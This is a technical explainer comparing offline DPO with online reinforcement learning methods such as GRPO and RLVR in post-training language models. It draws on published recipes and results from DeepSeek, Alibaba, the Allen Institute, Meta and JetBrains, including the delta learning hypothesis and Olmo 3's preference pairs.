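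The method, called FEST, splits the DPO update into two parts. One part raises the probability of the chosen answer, which is a weighted form of SFT. The other lowers the probability of the model's own answer, which is REINFORCE with a negative reward. One version of FEST replaces the REINFORCE part with GRPO so that both datasets use the same kind of update. Yan and colleagues report that, in tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, FEST beat other ways of using the 128 solutions and matched methods that used the full set. In this work, DPO supplemented the main method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

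### Fixed data or the DPO loss

The evidence against fixed data is stronger than the evidence against the DPO loss. Tang and colleagues, Xu, Li and colleagues, and Lanchantin and colleagues all kept the loss the same while changing the source of the answers, and fresh answers gave better results with DPO, IPO and SLiC. Fewer studies have compared DPO and reinforcement learning using equally fresh answers, but they show no consistent advantage for reinforcement learning.

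Competitive programming is the most serious counterexample, since PPO clearly beat iterated DPO in experiments by Xu, Fu and colleagues. But PPO also trained on far more new programs, so the result could reflect the amount of fresh data as well as the loss function.

A developer who replaced offline DPO with online GRPO in 2025 changed both the training algorithm and the source of the answers. Experiments on 8-billion-parameter models suggest that fresh answers would account for most of the improvement, and that refreshing them every 10 or even 100 updates could be enough. Meta had partly done this with DPO for Llama 3 through repeated rounds of annotation, though at much longer intervals. Developers may still have good reasons to prefer GRPO, such as its use of every sampled answer, but these experiments don't show that it produces better models than online DPO.

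### When fixed data did as well

Fresh answers helped least when the starting model already gave good answers often. In one of Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, the best answers were about 203 tokens long, the average length in the dataset. Offline DPO, online DPO, PPO and even SFT on the chosen answers performed similarly, and sampling new answers more often made no clear difference. The policy hardly had to change, so the original data remained relevant.

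Fixed pairs can also work better when their two answers are clearly different. Offline DPO lowered the probability of chosen answers with Pythia on AlpacaFarm data but raised it with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that Mistral's greater capacity and the wider differences between UltraFeedback's answers made the increase possible. Developers have also used offline data successfully with delta learning, a later method that depends on the difference in quality between the answers in each fixed pair.

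An early direct comparison also found no advantage for online training. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that its offline methods performed about as well as PPO without careful tuning. But many PPO implementations of the time worked poorly, so matching one is weak evidence that fresh answers don't matter. The paper also notes that its methods don't deal with answers outside the training data, which could hurt their performance on more complex tasks.

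*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* questions whether preference training is needed when an AI model supplies the feedback. It attributes nearly all the gains from preference training to the common practice of using a weaker model to write the SFT answers than to judge the pairs. Zephyr, for example, used GPT-3.5 to write the dialogues and GPT-4 to score the preference data. If a developer can get SFT answers from the stronger model, both offline and online training may add little.

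Good labels can also matter more than freshly sampled answers, as the experiments with small PaLM 2 judges showed. A team that has careful human comparisons but no reliable judge for new answers may therefore do better with its fixed dataset.

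## What developers disclosed about returning to online reinforcement learning

Between early 2024 and mid-2025, five developers that had released DPO models began using online reinforcement learning. Some dropped DPO, and others used both.

| Developer | Recipe with DPO | Later recipe |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM (January 2024): SFT, DPO | DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) and V3 (December 2024): SFT, GRPO |
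| Alibaba | Qwen2 (July 2024): SFT, offline DPO, online DPO | Qwen2.5 (late 2024): SFT, offline DPO, GRPO; Qwen3 (April 2025): alternating SFT and reinforcement learning |
| Allen Institute | Tülu 2 (November 2023): SFT, DPO | Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 (November 2024): SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Meta | Llama 3 (July 2024): six rounds of SFT and DPO | Llama 4 (April 2025): light SFT, online reinforcement learning, light DPO |
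| Mistral AI | Mixtral (December 2023): SFT, DPO | Magistral (June 2025): GRPO with checked answers |

Of the five, Meta is the clearest case of a return to online reinforcement learning, because it had used PPO for Llama 2 before it chose DPO for Llama 3. As far as their reports show, DeepSeek and Mistral AI started with DPO, so online reinforcement learning was new to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not in the table because they may never have relied on DPO for their main models.

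### DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* a month after it reported using DPO for DeepSeek LLM. It used GRPO again for DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, two months before Meta published its case for DPO. The retreat from DPO therefore started while the method was still spreading, and the later success of DeepSeek-R1 can't explain why the retreat began.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 with SFT on 1.5 million examples and then with GRPO, using two kinds of reward in the GRPO stage. It used rule-based rewards where a rule could check the answer. For example, the model had to put its final answer to a math problem in a box, and a compiler ran its programs against test cases. For other tasks, a reward model compared the answer with a known answer or, for tasks such as creative writing, judged it without a reference.

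DeepSeek preferred rule-based rewards where possible because they are harder for a policy to exploit than a learned score. It chose GRPO to avoid training a value model. A value model the size of V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 10.7 terabytes of memory in training, at 16 bytes per parameter. DPO needs no value model either, so this is a reason to choose GRPO over PPO, but not over DPO. A more relevant reason is that reinforcement learning improved benchmark scores most where DeepSeek had little SFT data.

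DeepSeek also kept using preference pairs, but it returned to training a reward model on them instead of training the policy on them directly. For V3's reward model, it added to each pair the reasoning that led to the judgment.

V3 scored 90.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 74.7 for its predecessor V2.5, but the gain can't all be attributed to GRPO, because V3 also had a new base model and SFT data produced with the help of an internal version of DeepSeek-R1. When DeepSeek added data of this kind to V2.5's training, the model's score rose from 74.6 to 83.2 percent and its answers doubled in length.

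Alibaba at first replaced only the online stage of its DPO training. For Qwen2.5, it used GRPO for that stage and kept the offline DPO stage from Qwen2. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the two stages covered different kinds of tasks.

The offline stage covered mathematics, programming, logic and instruction following, where right answers exist but reward models are poor at recognizing them. As with Qwen2, programs sorted the model's own answers into right and wrong, which gave about 150,000 pairs for one epoch of DPO. The GRPO stage used a reward model trained to judge qualities such as truthfulness, helpfulness and conciseness. This stage sampled eight answers per question and started with the questions whose answers varied most in score.

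Most later recipes used reinforcement learning for problems that a program can check, where Alibaba had used DPO. Alibaba argued that with DPO, a developer can prepare the training signal in advance and people can review it before it reaches the model. That practical advantage doesn't depend on DPO being better for teaching mathematics. Alibaba published no scores from before and after each stage and gave no reason for replacing online DPO with GRPO. Qwen3 then left DPO out. Its larger models went through SFT on long reasoning, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a second round of SFT and a broader round of reinforcement learning.

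### Tülu 3, stage by stage

The Allen Institute's disclosures are the most useful because Lambert and colleagues published the model after every stage and described what had failed. They trained three sizes of Llama 3.1, starting with supervised fine-tuning on about 939,000 examples.

For the DPO stage, Tülu 3's developers updated the UltraFeedback procedure, using a pool of 22 models and GPT-4o as the judge, and formed the pairs much as Zephyr's developers had. Some pairs were on-policy, meaning that one answer came from Tülu 3's own SFT model and the other from a different model. Among the pairs that reused SFT prompts, 19,444 were on-policy and 96,911 were not. Adding on-policy answers raised the average score above that achieved with other models' answers alone. The final mixtures had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

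Before settling on a loss, Lambert and colleagues tried several on an early SFT model, using UltraFeedback each time:

| | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no preference training | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Length-normalized DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

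$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The developers set β to 5, which is 50 times the usual 0.1. But dividing by the answer's length in tokens reduces the factor to 0.1 for a 50-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token answer.

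Length-normalized DPO was the only method in the Tülu 3 tests that improved on the SFT model, but it was tried six times and ordinary DPO only once. The best run differed from one that scored 53.4 only in making one pass over the data instead of three, the number that Zephyr and Tülu 2 had made standard. The learning rate mattered as much. At 70 billion parameters, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ beat 2 × 10⁻⁷ by 1.6 points on one mixture of preference pairs and lost to it by 3.2 on another. I think these tests are better evidence about the effect of training settings than about which loss function works best.

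Lambert and colleagues later compared DPO with PPO on the same prompts, using a reward model trained on the DPO pairs. PPO's average score was slightly lower. It took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one, a roughly 14-fold difference in machine-hours. They had trained the reward model only once and hadn't tuned it, and they acknowledge that more work might have put PPO ahead. They kept DPO for preference training and used PPO only for RLVR.

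The table shows the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
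| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |

In the model family that introduced the term RLVR, DPO produced most of the gain after SFT: 4.1 of 4.5 points at 8 billion parameters, all 3.6 points at 70 billion and about two thirds of the gain at 405 billion. AlpacaEval accounts for nearly half of DPO's gain at 8 billion parameters and about nine tenths at 405 billion.

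At the two smaller model sizes, RLVR changed the average score so little that the change could be due to chance. SFT runs that differed only in their random seed varied by 0.3 points at 8 billion parameters and by 2.6 points at 70 billion. The team also chose the final 8-billion-parameter checkpoint for its MATH and IFEval scores, which biases those two results upward.

In the largest model, DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points, and RLVR then raised it by 7.4. The team used only MATH's training problems for that RLVR run and stopped after 75 updates because it ran out of compute, though the score was still rising. At 8 billion parameters, preference pairs written specially for mathematics and programming had also failed to improve scores on the tests they were meant for. The team therefore had reason to add RLVR for particular skills, but DPO remained the better method for general chat.

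Online DPO was among the failures Lambert and colleagues reported for Tülu 3. They ran it on math problems for 200,000 sampled episodes, starting from one of their DPO models, and saw little or no improvement on GSM8K and a decline on MATH. Lanchantin and colleagues later got large gains from online DPO on mathematics, but they judged answers with a program, whereas the Tülu team used a reward model. The Tülu team also didn't pursue the method for long. OLMo 2, which the Allen Institute released the same month as Tülu 3, went through the same three stages.

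### What a checker changes

In the earlier GRPO example, two of eight answers to the pencil question were right. For a program that checks the final answer, it makes no difference how the other six went wrong:

| Solutions | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 count four groups of three pencils | $1.60 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 multiply 12 by 40 cents | $4.80 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 round the price of one pencil to 13 cents | $1.56 | 0 | −0.58 |
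| 1 runs out of space | none | 0 | −0.58 |

Nobody has had to compare the answers or decide whether $1.56 is better than $4.80. If the next eight attempts include five correct ones, the program scores those too, and the advantages become +0.77 for each correct answer and −1.29 for each wrong one, which shifts the signal towards the remaining mistakes.

Paying people to label new answers is expensive, which is a good reason to collect preference pairs once and reuse them, as offline DPO does. An automatic checker can label new answers at almost no cost. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) points out that GRPO with rule-based rewards also removes the work of building preference data for DPO.

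DPO also loses its memory advantage when GRPO uses a checker. In the earlier 7-billion-parameter example, both methods keep only the policy and the reference model, which take 126 GB. Some developers also drop the KL penalty, which removes the reference model and would leave 112 GB in that example, plus memory for the copy that generates the answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model from the software company JetBrains that was trained this way.

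DPO can use a checker too, but a checker removes most of the reasons to avoid reinforcement learning.

Checkers have their own weaknesses. A solution that multiplies 40 by three and then adds another 40 for no good reason also reaches $1.60 and earns the full reward. Training can also fit the tests too closely. Tülu 3's RLVR prompts used the types of constraint found in IFEval, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4 percent on IFEval but only 24.3 percent on a similar test with new constraints. Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter chat model showed a similar gap, so RLVR isn't the only cause. *Sailing by the Stars* cites work in which random or incorrect rewards helped some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, about as much as correct ones. A higher score after RLVR therefore doesn't prove that the model learned from the checker's rewards.

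### Llama 4 and the room to explore

Meta gave the most direct argument against putting much DPO before reinforcement learning in its model announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Meta wrote that SFT and DPO can "over-constrain the model", which limits exploration during reinforcement learning and lowers accuracy in reasoning, programming and mathematics. It therefore used light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO.

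The argument makes sense given how group-relative advantages work. Two models could each get half of their answers right on a set of problems. If the first solves every problem on about half of its attempts, eight samples for a problem will include both right and wrong answers 99 percent of the time. If the second always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest, its eight samples will be all right or all wrong, so it learns nothing. Both models would get about the same score on a test of single answers, but only the first could improve through reinforcement learning. Heavy training on fixed answers could make a model more like the second.

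Meta had Llama models mark the easy examples in its SFT data, then removed more than half of the data for Llama 4 Maverick and 95 percent for Behemoth, a two-trillion-parameter model that was still in training. During reinforcement learning, it alternated between updating the model and using it to filter out prompts that had become too easy. The final DPO stage dealt with remaining problems with response quality.

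The claim is an experienced developer's report rather than a measurement, because Meta published no scores for a version with heavier SFT or with DPO first. The models' reception doesn't help settle it. Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025) says that independent test results ranged from medium to bad and that hosting problems probably caused some of the odd ones.

Other work supports the point about SFT. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that models given SFT only on short examples could score higher at first than models given SFT on examples of varied length, but often did worse after reinforcement learning. Too little SFT is also a problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a search agent whose queries were all malformed, so every attempt failed in the same way and the reward stayed flat. After SFT on a few hundred good examples, some attempts passed.

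There is less evidence on DPO, and some of it suggests the opposite. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on GSM8K from both an SFT model and the DPO model trained from it. Both reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point, and starting from the stronger DPO model usually gave better test scores. These were short runs on grade-school problems, where a loss of variety would do little harm. Meta's warning concerned much larger runs on harder problems, so both could be right.

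### Long reasoning and agent tasks

Reasoning models gave developers another reason to train online. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, from a pretrained model using GRPO and no SFT. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside tags. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), behaviors such as checking earlier steps and trying other approaches appeared during training. A fixed set of answers sampled before training would have contained few examples of these behaviors.

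Online training adds the chance to reinforce a new behaviour as soon as it appears. Long reasoning is not in itself a reason to prefer GRPO, because a 10,000-token solution receives a single judgement, just as it would in a preference pair.

Online reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. *DeepSeek-R1* says the base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from because its pretraining data included a large amount of mathematics and code. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek alternated SFT and reinforcement learning for R1. Mistral AI also used reinforcement learning for Magistral Medium, starting from an existing chat model and without training it on another model's reasoning. Mistral still used DPO, in an online form, for Ministral 3 the following January.

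The limits of fixed data are clearer in agent tasks, in which a model calls tools and acts on the results. If the model sends a search query that isn't in the dataset, the dataset can't supply the results. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes how to train a model to plan trips, with up to 60 tool calls per attempt. Training starts with SFT on a stronger model's successful attempts and continues with GRPO on about 1,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each. Early in GRPO training, a plan earns partial credit for each requirement it meets, but by the last epoch it earns a reward only if it meets them all. Partial credit matters most at the start, when the model may fail all eight attempts.

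Online training is also expensive for agents, because each attempt involves many calls to outside tools. For that reason, *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO to train research agents. An SFT model made several attempts at each task, another model scored them, and pairing the two best with the two worst produced about 21,000 preference pairs.

### The cost of generating answers

Software that generates answers and trains on them at the same time, on separate GPUs, made online training practical for more developers. Meta reports that such a system made training about ten times as efficient as with its previous system. For Mellum 2, JetBrains allowed answers from a policy up to two updates old, and the Tülu team always trained on the second-latest batch of answers. With this lag, much of this "online" reinforcement learning is slightly semi-online on Lanchantin and colleagues' scale.

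The compute needed for generation depends heavily on the length of the answers. In Tülu 3's largest run, which limited answers to 1,024 tokens, 16 GPUs spent about 550 seconds generating each batch and 240 GPUs spent about 1,500 seconds training on it. That is about 2.4 GPU-hours of generation and 100 of training. For Olmo 3, a later Allen Institute family that includes models with long reasoning, generating the answers took 5 to 14 times as much compute as training on them. Even with short answers, Tülu 3's full RLVR run at 8 billion parameters took 520 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for DPO.

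Training does not use all of the generated answers. For Mellum 2, JetBrains generated about one and a half times as many answers as it needed and discarded any group in which every answer received the same reward.

Splitting generation from training can also introduce errors, because the two systems run different software and can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Mellum 2, a tiny difference can send a token to a different expert and change its probability a lot. If the generating system gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the training system gives it 0.3, the update would treat the token as three times as likely as before, although the model hasn't changed. Kojic and colleagues compute the ratio of the two probabilities for every token and leave out tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range.

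The checkers also need machines, and JetBrains ran them on a separate cluster, with a sandbox for code and a program for comparing mathematical answers. The system had to distinguish answers that couldn't be scored from temporary checker failures, because otherwise training would penalize correct answers whenever a checker was down. DPO on a fixed dataset has none of these problems, and *What Broke & Why* still calls reinforcement learning the slowest and most fragile stage of training.

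### Recipes with no preference stage

By 2026 some developers went straight from SFT to RLVR. Mellum 2, which has 12 billion parameters and uses 2.5 billion of them for each token, is a well-documented example. JetBrains trained one version to answer directly and another to reason first, and gave each its own SFT and reinforcement learning runs. Each reinforcement learning run drew on about 260,000 prompts:

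| Share of prompts, percent | Direct answers | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23 | 28 |
| Programming | 22 | 22 |
| Instruction following | 19 | 21 |
| Tool use | 14 | 12 |
| Logic puzzles and similar tasks | 13 | 13 |
| Knowledge | 9 | 4 |

Kojic and colleagues explain that a program could check the answer to every prompt, so they didn't need a reward model, whose errors might have obscured the useful signal. This slightly oversimplifies their method, because their checkers include a language model that grades free-form answers. Still, their mix of prompts shows how far checkable tasks had spread beyond school mathematics. For one set of office tasks, the checker replays the model's actions on calendars and email and compares the outcome with the correct one.

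The reason is specific to a coding assistant. Few programs can check whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is polite, so Mellum 2 had to learn such things from SFT examples of ordinary conversation and safe responses. Its training shows that a developer can do without a DPO stage, but JetBrains didn't report a version with one, so we don't know whether DPO would have helped.

*What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work with checkable rewards. However, the usual path it describes starts from a published chat model rather than one that has only been pretrained. The company that released the chat model may already have trained it on preferences, possibly with DPO.

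## Where DPO remains in pipelines for reasoning models

JetBrains took Mellum 2 straight from SFT to reinforcement learning, but some developers of reasoning models kept a DPO stage between the two. The Allen Institute measured the effect of that stage most thoroughly, in its Olmo 3 models of November 2025. Unusually, most of Olmo 3's DPO pairs combine a chosen answer from a large model with a rejected answer from a much smaller one, and nobody checks which is better.

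### Learning from the gap between two answers

The rule comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when the better one is no better than what the model already writes. Training the model to imitate that answer would not help and could make it worse.

Suppose a model gets the pencil question right 80 percent of the time, a weaker model 60 percent and a still weaker one 30 percent. SFT on the 60 percent model's answers would lower the first model's accuracy. But if DPO uses those as the chosen answers and the 30 percent model's as the rejected ones, the chosen answer is right and the rejected one wrong in 42 percent of the pairs, and the reverse is true in only 12 percent. In the rest, both are right or both are wrong. On balance, the pairs still push the model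 towards the right answer, $1.60.

Geng and colleagues first tested this on UltraFeedback, after removing every answer from models that were about as good as, or better than, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. The table gives averages over eight tests.

| | Before | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
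| Llama 3.2 3B, weak UltraFeedback pairs | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weak UltraFeedback pairs | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The harm from SFT is clear, but the gains from DPO are small. The smallest gain is 0.4 points, close to the 0.3-point variation across random seeds in Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT runs. Reversing the pairs in the last test lowered the average to 63.2, which is some evidence that the direction of the gap mattered.

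A simpler experiment had a much larger effect. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected answer had two, it used 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. The DPO loss had trained the model to favor more headings, without limiting it to three.

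### Matching Tülu 3 with weaker models

In the most practical test, Geng and colleagues repeated Tülu 3's DPO stage at 8 billion parameters. They kept the SFT model and prompts but replaced the pool of 22 models and the GPT-4o judge with two small models. This avoided about $10,000 in labeling costs and cut the computation for generating answers to about 6 percent of the original.

| Preference pairs | Chosen model's own average | Average after DPO |
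|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets did as well as the original, but it isn't the best evidence for the hypothesis because its chosen answers were not weak in every subject. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote those answers, scored 63.1 percent on MATH, compared with 31.2 for the SFT model. The SFT model's rise to 42.6 after DPO could therefore have come from good mathematics in the chosen answers.

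The Llama pairs give a cleaner result on GSM8K, where the SFT model scored 76.0 percent and Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7. DPO, which used the contrast between the 3-billion-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models' answers, raised the SFT model's score to 81.5. Geng and Lambert (2026) report in *Research in the Wild* that SFT on the larger model's answers lowered the score to 70.3, and SFT on the smaller model's answers lowered it to 46.4.

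Model size was a good substitute for a judge. When GPT-4o relabeled the best dataset, its labels matched the size rule on 80.5 percent of pairs, and training on them gave an average score of 62.9. The recipe also raised the score of OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter SFT model from 50.0 to 55.0, while OLMo 2's own preference data raised it to 54.8.

To find out how large the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers should be, Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored samples of the answers from 1 to 5. The average after DPO rose with the score gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then leveled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered less once they were about as good as the trained model's own.

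Two pairings made the model worse, both with chosen answers written by the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected answers written by the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell during training. A rejected answer from a 32-billion-parameter model is usually better than anything an 8-billion-parameter model would write, so DPO was probably training the model to avoid good answers. Nvidia had made the same objection to DPO when it designed RPO.

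### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model that sorts points into two classes. The model is a direction θ in d-dimensional space, and it classifies a point by which side of the plane perpendicular to θ the point falls on. If θ* is the true direction, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and θ*.

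Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The student trains to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's. The average update then points along

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The component of this vector along θ* is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however bad both are. The remaining components come from the teachers' errors. Training improves the student if

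$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0 N$$

where N measures how closely those errors line up with the student's own. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so N is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80 percent accurate and teachers that are 70 and 60 percent accurate, the left side is about 0.10. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of such teacher pairs improve the student. Training still has to stop in time, because the errors eventually outweigh the useful part.

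The proof assumes that the teachers' errors are random, but language models probably share many errors because they learn from overlapping web text and often from one another's outputs. The theorem shows that weak pairs can work without establishing that a particular pair of language models will.

### How the Allen Institute built Olmo 3's pairs

Olmo 3 has a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Each is available with 7 or 32 billion parameters, and both go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data for each stage.

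For the Think models, Qwen3 32B generated the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, both with reasoning included. The older UltraFeedback procedure would have needed a varied pool of models, but few open models showed their reasoning. The team filtered the chosen answers, for example to remove mentions of other companies' models, but did not filter the rejected ones, because a bad rejected answer may make the contrast more useful. DPO training made one pass over the final dataset of 200,000 prompts.

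The Instruct models also used pairs labeled by a GPT model. The team first updated the UltraFeedback procedure with a better judge and stronger models, but the new pairs gave worse results than OLMo 2's. Most models in the pool were now good, so the chosen and rejected answers were often too similar. The team fixed this by including answers from weak models for every prompt and always rejecting the worst answer, whereas Zephyr's recipe had picked the rejected answer at random.

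Large models also write longer answers than small ones, so the size rule produces pairs with a length bias. For chat and multi-turn conversations, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. They left the bias in for reasoning tasks, where longer answers helped.

The effects of other choices were harder to predict. More pairs didn't always help, so the team tuned dataset size along with the learning rate. Adding programming prompts lowered programming scores. Geng and Lambert also report that one SFT model scored lower than another but was much better after DPO. A team that picks its SFT model by benchmark score alone could therefore choose the worse starting point.

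### DPO compared with more SFT

Ettinger and colleagues took a development version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model after SFT and trained it further in two separate runs. One continued SFT on the chosen answers, and the other used DPO on the pairs.

| | SFT model | More SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
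| Big-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| AGI Eval (exams) | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
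| IFEval (instructions) | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

More SFT on the better answers lowered every score, while DPO, which trained the model to prefer those same answers to worse ones, raised seven of the ten. Zephyr had shown the same pattern in chat, but these gains were in mathematics, science and programming.

DPO lowered scores by 0.6 points on MMLU, 1.1 on Big-Bench Hard and 4.5 on IFEval. IFEval is one of the noisier tests, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points between repeated evaluations of the same model, but that noise is too small to explain a 4.5-point drop.

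It is odd that imitating Qwen3 32B's answers did harm, since that model averaged 83.2 and beat the SFT model on all ten tests. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the SFT model had already learned from better examples during its first round of SFT, which covered about 2.3 million examples. They didn't test this explanation.

### DPO before reinforcement learning

In a second experiment, Ettinger and colleagues tested whether DPO still helps when reinforcement learning follows it. They ran RLVR for 1,000 steps from the 7-billion-parameter SFT model and from the DPO model.

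| | SFT | SFT, DPO | SFT, RLVR | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| Big-Bench Hard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| AGI Eval | 77.2 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 |
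| HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |

DPO added 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 points with it, so reinforcement learning didn't make the DPO stage redundant. DPO alone also scored higher on average than RLVR alone. DPO helped most on programming and AIME 2024, while RLVR helped most on IFEval, where it more than recovered what DPO had lost. Adding RLVR after DPO slightly lowered both programming scores and the AIME 2024 score.

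These scores come from one run of each recipe. The variation Ettinger and colleagues measured between repeated evaluations suggests that chance in the testing would move a ten-test average by only about 0.2 points, but this doesn't include differences between training runs. GPQA, the noisiest of the tests, accounts for a third of DPO's 2.2-point advantage after RLVR.

The result bears on Meta's warning about Llama 4 that DPO can limit exploration during reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 DPO model did choose tokens with less variety than the SFT model, but it was more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in k attempts, for values of k up to 32. Reinforcement learning therefore had more correct solutions to reinforce. Meta's concern may still hold for other data, since Olmo 3's pairs came from a much stronger model and could teach new ways of solving problems.

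Longer reinforcement learning might also narrow the gap. On tasks that RLVR trained directly, the SFT model often caught up or came close. The team later extended the 32-billion-parameter Think model's run from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and hadn't clearly leveled off, so 1,000 steps may be too few to judge how far the SFT model could have improved.

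The released models show how much DPO's effect depends on the starting point. Each cell gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The scores for Think 32B use the original 750-step run.

| | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |
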